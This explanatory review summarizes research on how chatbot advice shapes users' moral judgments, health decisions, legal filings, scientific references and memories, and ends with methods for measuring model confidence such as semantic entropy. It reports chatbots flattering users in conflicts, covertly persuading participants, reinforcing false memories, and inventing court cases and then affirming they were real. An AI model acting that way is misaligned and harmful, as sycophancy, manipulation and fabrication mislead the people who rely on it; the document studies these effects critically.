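A chatbot's advice may influence people because they find its arguments convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this explanation in May 2023 with the bridge dilemma, and reported the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They took two of the earlier answers, one for pushing and one against it, and made a second version of each by deleting everything except the recommendation. They analyzed 1,269 participants, using the same exclusion rule as before.

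| Stated source | Form of the advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | With reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | Without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Participants followed advice without reasons at least as often as advice with reasons, whoever supposedly gave it. They did notice the reasons, though, and rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with them (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without them (3.29).

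Krügel and colleagues suggest that people want to escape the dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, and any advice offers relief. After following it, people look for a justification, a process psychologists call rationalization. Krügel and colleagues see signs of this in the ratings by participants who followed reasoned advice. These participants rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority than the moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19) but found its advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was identical. In this account, participants who could not justify their choice by the advisor's authority justified it by the quality of the argument instead.

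The ratings may also reflect who chose to follow the advice, since they cover only those people. Someone who thinks little of chatbots may follow one only when its advice seems especially plausible, and that alone would raise the average rating among chatbot followers compared with people who followed a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues reply that random assignment should have made the groups alike. It did for the full groups, but participants decided whether to follow the advice after they were assigned, so the followers in each group may still differ. *Justification optional*, the published version of the study, is more cautious and says only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

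### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used problems that people might bring to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the generous one. Participants, all in the United Kingdom, marked their judgment on a 100-point scale with one option at each end. The researchers excluded only people who failed an attention check, about 4% to 7% of each sample, so these experiments largely avoid the problem of the trolley studies.

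In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a doctorate instead of ChatGPT made no measurable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had set up AdviceAI to be either helpful or useless while people tried it out. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version 71 points lower than the helpful one. Both versions then gave the same selfish or generous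 advice about the dilemma, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in how far the two versions moved people's judgments. Among people who used the helpful version, selfish advice moved judgments about 18 points toward the selfish option, and generous advice moved them about 6 points toward the generous one.

Users can rely on a chatbot without trusting it. Someone who has seen a chatbot talk nonsense may still follow its next piece of advice if the advice looks sensible.

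The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. All participants read a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some also read the original reasons, others read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma that kept the advice about the same length, and the rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

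The recommendation alone moved judgments about 7 points toward the selfish option. Adding good reasons did not significantly increase the shift, although the averages imply a total shift of roughly 10 points, so a small benefit remains possible. With absurd reasons, judgments moved about 7 points toward the generous option instead. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. The safer conclusion is that absurd reasons can cancel the effect of advice, not that they reliably turn people against it.

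Landes and colleagues explain their results as deference, which means treating an advisor's recommendation as a reason to believe it. They think people quickly check advice for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough. Philosophers object to moral deference because a person who only adopts a conclusion doesn't learn why it is right, and so is no better prepared for the next decision.

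This explanation fits more of the evidence than escape does. Advice changed people's decisions even about a used laptop, a choice few people would be desperate to escape. If people wanted only a way out of a dilemma, an absurd argument for one option should have worked nearly as well as a sensible one. Escape may still add to the effect when the choice is painful, but testing that would require varying how hard the dilemma is, which neither team did. Rationalization is compatible with both explanations, since it concerns what people tell themselves after following the advice.

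A more flattering interpretation is that users are reasoning rather than deferring to the chatbot. A bare recommendation may prompt them to think of the reasons for it themselves and give those reasons more weight. In these dilemmas the reasons are easy to see. Anyone who reads that the laptop would fetch $300 online knows why someone might sell it there, and anyone who reads about the bridge knows that pushing the stranger saves five lives. The chatbot's written arguments would then add little because they contain nothing new. They might matter more in a dilemma where the relevant considerations are harder to find.

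In either case, the quality of a chatbot's reasoning seems to do little to protect users. People reacted against arguments about sentient laptops, but a chatbot whose advice is inconsistent usually gives sensible-sounding reasons for both verdicts.

### Does the change last?

Most of these experiments measured judgments within minutes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked people again two weeks later. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and aged 23 on average, rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. Four of the conversations were about the event they had just rated, and four were about something neutral,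 such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

The chatbot that discussed the events had secret instructions to change people's minds. It argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| Events | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
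| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at the follow-up. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less, and less consistently. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice it was trying to persuade them.

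Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, except when the user's rating was exactly 5. A rating of 8 reflects partly what the person thinks and partly chance, such as a hasty reading, so unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate again, and unusually low ones tend to rise. The average for the neutral conversations can hide this drift because the rises and falls offset each other.

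Teng and colleagues answered this objection well for the immediate effect. They split the events paired with neutral conversations into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while ratings of the events that the chatbot discussed moved in the direction it argued for.

The comparison with the neutral group is weaker evidence for a lasting effect of the chatbot than for an immediate one. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral group had fallen too, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. They point out that ratings of the discussed events held steady over the same period, but this compares only the second rating with the third. If high ratings fall within two weeks when nobody argues for leniency, at least part of the lasting drop for the discussed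 events might have happened without the chatbot.

Participants in the neutral conversations talked about pets rather than the manager, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about an event for five minutes. And because the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the study is better evidence of what a manipulative developer could do than of what happens when an ordinary chatbot gives one piece of advice.

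### The case for trusting the advice

If a chatbot's moral advice were as good as an expert's, its influence could be welcome. Several blind comparisons suggest that people find the advice that good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The *Times* had published all 20 after GPT-4's release. To reduce differences in style, the researchers gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example.

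Their first study had panels of 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 18 experts in ethics, including four pastors and a rabbi. Some participants rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source, and found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Others chose between the two and preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for the online panel, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students, but only the online panel's preference was statistically distinguishable from an even split. Only 11 experts made this choice, too few to rule out a clear preference for either source.

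In a second study, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew. When participants saw only the dilemma, they preferred an AI advisor in 27.4% of cases. When they saw both pieces of advice, they chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases if the sources were named and 53.7% if they were not. The increase from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from which advisor they would want to which piece of advice was more useful. The smaller difference between named and unnamed advice is cleaner evidence that some people rate advice lower because it comes from AI.

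Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with the newer GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the same column. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equal in nuance. In another part of the study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

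These results make it unlikely that the models' advice on such dilemmas was plainly bad. Hundreds of readers and a small panel of experts compared it with a leading philosopher's advice and did not find it worse on average. Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so the approval of thoughtful readers is some of the best available evidence of quality.

But people can prefer a chatbot's advice even when it is inconsistent. Each comparison used only one answer from the model for each dilemma, so it couldn't show whether the model would give the same advice again. If a chatbot advises one person to report a friend's affair and another, in the same situation, to keep quiet, people might prefer both answers to the columnist's. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the story was retold from a different viewpoint.

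Users can also prefer advice that is wrong. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its writing together. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes the same criticism of an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in which 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the contrast in polish may have been large. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports Terwiesch's account of Appiah's explanation, which is that AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". An average of common opinion will seem sensible to most readers, but it will also repeat whatever most people get wrong.

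Ratings of advice are also a poor guide to its influence. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the generous advice 79 out of 100 and that of the selfish advice 39. In the second experiment, the selfish advice influenced participants more than the generous advice did.

### When the advice takes the user's side

Unlike readers of "The Ethicist", who judge advice about a stranger's problem, people who ask a chatbot about their own quarrel have a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that tested how sycophantic advice, in which the chatbot says they did nothing wrong, affects users.

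In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The forum's readers judged the narrator to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o sided with the narrator. Participants read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

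| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophantic advice on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

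Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source significantly changed these effects. As in the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people trusted the advisor less when they believed it was an AI, but its advice influenced them just as much. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported more trust in the chatbot that gave them, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more sycophantic.

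The paper's title goes a little beyond the evidence, because every participant got either approval or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group after finding that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show a difference between the two kinds of advice, but not how much of it comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions and letters, not whether anyone made up with the other person.

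The live chat, which is the closest to ordinary use, produced the smallest effects. Participants knew far more about the conflict than the chatbot did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in an earlier version of the paper that they asked participants for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some of these participants may have been in the right, in which case less willingness to apologize was not a worse outcome.

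When researchers gave 11 models each party's version of the same dispute, the models on average judged neither person to be in the wrong in nearly half of the cases. If two people who have fallen out each consult such a chatbot, both may come away surer of themselves and slower to apologize, so even a modest effect on each person matters. Cheng and colleagues' experiments involved only one party to each conflict, so this is an inference from two separate findings. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on participants who saw the advisor as objective, and many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

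## From wrong answers to decisions, documents and lasting beliefs

Most experiments on chatbot advice end with a rating or a stated intention, so they don't show what people go on to do. Evidence of that is better in law than in health. When a lawyer cites an invented case, a judge usually describes what happened in a written decision, and researchers can count those decisions. Nobody keeps a similar record of patients who stayed at home because a chatbot reassured them, so most of the evidence on health concerns harm that experiments suggest is likely.

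### Health decisions

In 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a randomized trial with 1,298 members of the UK public. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, such as a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

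| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their ordinary resources | 47.0% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming medical conditions than people who didn't, and no better at deciding where to seek care. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such a gap can come from how people interact with the chatbot as well as from the model's errors.

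Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out part of the scenario. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations. That success rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower than when the models received the full scenario, and it fell by about as much again in the users' final answers. The models usually suggested more than one condition, most of them wrong, and users had no good way to pick the right one.

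Chance and wording also affected the advice users received. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to get emergency care.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and the companies have since replaced all three models. More recent tests still find problems, but the results depend heavily on the cases. In a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) summarizes, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The three chatbots in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* gave the right level of care in 27 of 30 answers and too low a level in only one. That test used ten complete case descriptions, several of textbook emergencies such as a stroke.

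Patients often leave out an important detail because they don't know it is important. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and the patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. In July 2026 they ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models gave home-care advice in nine of the 12 first replies, before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication.

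A user who stops reading after the advice about toast and bananas never reaches the follow-up questions. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask first, none of the 12 opening replies gave home-care advice. Even without the instruction, the models corrected eight of nine dangerous plans once the patient mentioned them. The test used only four cases, so it illustrates how a conversation can go wrong but can't show how often this happens.

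Documented injuries are much rarer. In August 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so the link to ChatGPT rests on his account. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning.

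A single case can't show how many people chatbots harm, and larger studies mostly haven't measured this. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that the symptom-checking studies it covers largely measured what people intended to do, not whether they followed advice or sought care. The small number of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

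### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that he had filed the claim too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up.

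The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca* decision of June 2023 traces how the invented cases got past several chances to stop them:

- Schwartz searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access.
- Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the March 2023 filing, checked its style but none of its cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.
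- Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it, and neither he nor Schwartz withdrew the filing.
- When Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it.

Schwartz did try to verify the chatbot's answer, but he should have rejected it when his search failed. His error shows why researchers separate checking an answer from rejecting it. LoDuca made a different error by relying on a colleague rather than a chatbot. When a colleague's draft contains an invented case, the next reader may not know that AI was involved.

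Castel did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He reasoned that federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file, and that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

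Similar cases have since become routine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

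The numbers now seem to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem because he has found so few cases.

Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably add the most to the latest quarters. Better models may also have changed the kind of error. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that cite real decisions for points those decisions don't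 support, or rely on rulings that a higher court has set aside. These errors are harder for a judge to notice.

Courts often penalize people who file invented cases. An Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented woman's arguments as abandoned because she gave no valid authority for them. The errors have also reached rulings. Entries from spring 2026 in Charlotin's database include an arbitration award that a Quebec court annulled for relying on nonexistent authorities and a Georgia trial court order that the state's supreme court threw out. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in the Georgia case as having used AI.

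### Who is responsible

Courts have usually held lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever tool they used. Ordinary customers are in a different position, and the best-known ruling involving one is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travelers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already flown. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

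The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. For that claim to succeed, the company must owe the customer a duty of care and negligently make an untrue or misleading statement, and the customer must reasonably rely on the statement and lose something as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 for the fare difference.

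Air Canada's chatbot may not have run on a language model. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, so it would also apply to a company whose chatbot hallucinates. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

Schwartz and Moffatt both believed a chatbot, but their legal obligations differed. A lawyer has a professional duty to check sources, while a customer can generally rely on what a company says about its own prices. Blanchard and colleagues infer from such rulings that responsibility depends on how organizations and professionals check AI output, not only on whether they warned that it could be wrong.

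However, warnings have helped the developer of a general chatbot. In May 2025 a Georgia state court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and partly on the fact that the journalist had not believed the accusation. A case in which a user believed a false answer and was harmed as a result could turn out differently.

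### Invented references in the written record

Citing an invented court case can cost a lawyer money because the opposing side has good reason to look it up. Scientific papers have no opposing side, and reviewers rarely open every reference, so a wrong one can stay in print for years.

Two large audits from 2026 found a steep rise in invented references, but their counts differ. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, checked biomedical papers in the open archive PubMed Central. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

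Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in large scholarly databases, treated the share before ChatGPT as the normal rate of error, and attributed the rise since then to language models. They estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were invented, but did not try to prove that any particular reference was.

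Zhao's team estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers from August 2025 were invented. Papers in their sample had an average of 51 references, which makes roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about a twenty-seventh as many. Topaz's team counted only references it could individually classify as invented, and must have missed some. Zhao's team may have counted some real works that the databases lack, if authors have begun to cite more of them. The true number could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and both teams found that it was growing quickly.

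The errors are spread across many authors. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which a small share of the references matched no known publication, which is consistent with authors accepting a chatbot's list without checking every entry. Experts in language models make these errors too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

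Review catches only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in submissions to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3% of the invented ones remained. Later correction is even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

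Official reports have had the same problem. In May 2025 journalists found that a White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report on welfare compliance written for an Australian government department. The report contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, but the department said that the recommendations still stood. Nobody has shown that the false references in either report changed a policy.

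Invented references have begun to spread. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz said that other papers already cite some of them, and that 18 of one paper's 30 references were invented. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. Someone who checks a reference by searching for its title could find such an entry and wrongly conclude that the work exists.

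Zhao and colleagues also predict that future models will learn invented references from the papers they train on. Models have already picked up other errors this way. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to scanned papers from the 1950s, where software had apparently read across two columns of text. The term had since appeared in about 20 published papers, and several language models, including GPT-4o, reproduced it when completing scientific passages. Developers can remove such a phrase from the training text only after someone notices it.

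### False memories and corrections

People can also go on believing a false answer after they read it. In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a camera near where the robbers parked their car, although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in a survey. Others answered a language-model chatbot, which agreed with their wrong answers and added details. A control group got no questions at this stage.

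When the researchers tested everyone's memory, chatbot users had false memories on about 36% of the misleading points. That was more than three times the control group's rate and 1.7 times the rate among people who answered the same misleading questions in a survey. The chatbot's agreement and elaboration seem to have added to the effect of the questions. A week later, chatbot users still had about as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group.

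The chatbot in that experiment was told to reinforce mistakes, but sycophancy can lead an ordinary chatbot to do something similar when a user misremembers an event and asks about it. In a 2025 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary created some false memories, and a misleading chatbot created more. So even someone who has read the original may misremember it after a chatbot gets it wrong.

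Correcting a false claim helps but often doesn't remove all of its influence, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still referred to the paint and gas when they explained the fire. A correction works better when it offers another cause, such as arson, because readers then have an explanation to replace the false one.

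The same may apply to what chatbots write. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Spearing and colleagues in which warning people about AI as a source made them more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they had read. However, in the experiments where Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a model argue for conspiracy theories, a second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the beliefs created by the first. Those participants got a detailed rebuttal within minutes from the source that had misled them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and closes the window usually gets no correction.

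### Many users, one model

When many people rely on the same few models, they can all get the same wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question, of a kind it gets wrong 5% of the time. On average, 500 of them will get a wrong answer. If each answer is an independent draw, the actual number will nearly always fall between 450 and 550. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets a wrong one and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do.

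The average harm is the same, but a shared error is harder for users to discover. Two colleagues who compare answers will agree with each other, and each may take the agreement as confirmation. Switching chatbots doesn't always help, since all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 software packages. But a shared error is also easier for a company to fix. Once someone reports it, one change can correct the answer for everyone, which would be impossible with 10,000 separate human mistakes.

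Unstable moral advice spreads differently from false facts, because people in the same situation can get opposite answers. If a chatbot tells 6,000 of 10,000 such people to report a colleague and the other 4,000 to keep quiet, their colleagues face different consequences, and the only cause may be random variation in the chatbot's answers or the way someone phrased the question. Some of the 4,000 would have ignored either answer. In the trolley experiments, about 16% to 38% of people would have judged differently with the opposite advice, depending on how one treats the people whom the researchers excluded. If those rates applied here, chance would decide the judgment of about 640 to 1,520 of the 4,000.

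Friends and clergy also give conflicting advice, and nobody expects them to agree. The objection to inconsistency is stronger when an employer, a school or a public body provides the chatbot, because people can reasonably demand that an institution treat similar cases the same way. Making the advice consistent would also carry a risk, because if 10,000 people got the same bad verdict, the model would push all of them in the wrong direction.

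### What people would have believed otherwise

Counting a chatbot's errors is not enough to show that it leaves people worse off, because without the chatbot they would have asked a friend, searched the web or guessed, and made mistakes that way too. A chatbot that misleads 10 users in 100 still does good overall if 20 of the 100 would otherwise have been wrong and the mistakes are about equally serious.

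Researchers have compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use in only a few areas, with mixed results. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people were better at naming medical conditions with their ordinary resources than with the chatbots of 2024. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment on choosing a car, people who searched with a language model reported being more satisfied with the experience, even when their decisions were less accurate. For people who represent themselves in court, the alternative is often no legal help. Charlotin's database contains the filings that went wrong, so it can't show how many people used a chatbot to make a sound argument they couldn't have made alone.

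The strongest evidence of a benefit concerns conspiracy theories, which people had long found very hard to argue anyone out of. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* on experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in one. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been told to change their minds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but changed very little among people who talked with the model about something unrelated. The effect had not faded two months later, and it held even for people who called the belief important to their worldview.

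A likely reason is that the model could respond to the evidence each person gave, which a general article cannot do. It was also accurate. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. People who would otherwise have kept a false belief for years gave up part of it after a conversation of less than ten minutes.

The same experiment is also evidence that a chatbot's influence can last, which is worrying when the content is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later found that true arguments had no consistent advantage over false ones when a model was free to lie. The benefit in the 2024 study came from a model arguing for facts on topics such as the moon landing, where its training text contained plenty of good evidence. The result is less informative about questions on a rare disease or an obscure court case, where the training text contains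 little information and the user starts with no firm belief.

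## Showing users how sure the model is

A chatbot is more likely to be right about the moon landing than about a rare disease, but its answers usually sound equally sure about both. If users could see which answers were doubtful, they could focus their checking on those. This requires a measure of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, and users need to respond to it by rejecting wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

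### Where a confidence signal comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three main ways to measure a model's confidence. The cheapest uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. Many words consist of several tokens, so they average the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and convert the average into an uncertainty score for the word:

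uncertainty = 1 − exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k)

A word whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores about 0.29. However, these probabilities also depend on phrasing. A model that always names Lyon as the site of a conference might open its answer with "Lyon", "It" or "The". Each opening then has a modest probability, even though the city never changes.

Another way is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text, so it may produce "I'm 90% sure" because people often write that. The reply can still be informative, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's internal state partly reflects whether it can answer a question.

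The last way is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. This takes more computing, but it works even when a company hides the token probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so counting identical answers would make a model look less sure than it is. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between meanings. A simple version has three steps:

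1. Draw several answers to the same question, for example ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other. "Lyon" and "It took place in Lyon" belong together. "Lyon" and "France" don't, because a conference in France need not have been in Lyon.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p_c is the share of answers in group c:

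SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose five of the ten answers mean Lyon, three mean Geneva and two mean Turin. Then:

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The score is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 when each means something different. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers that all named Lyon would also score 2.30. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used nearly the same formula for moral verdicts, with fixed labels instead of groups.

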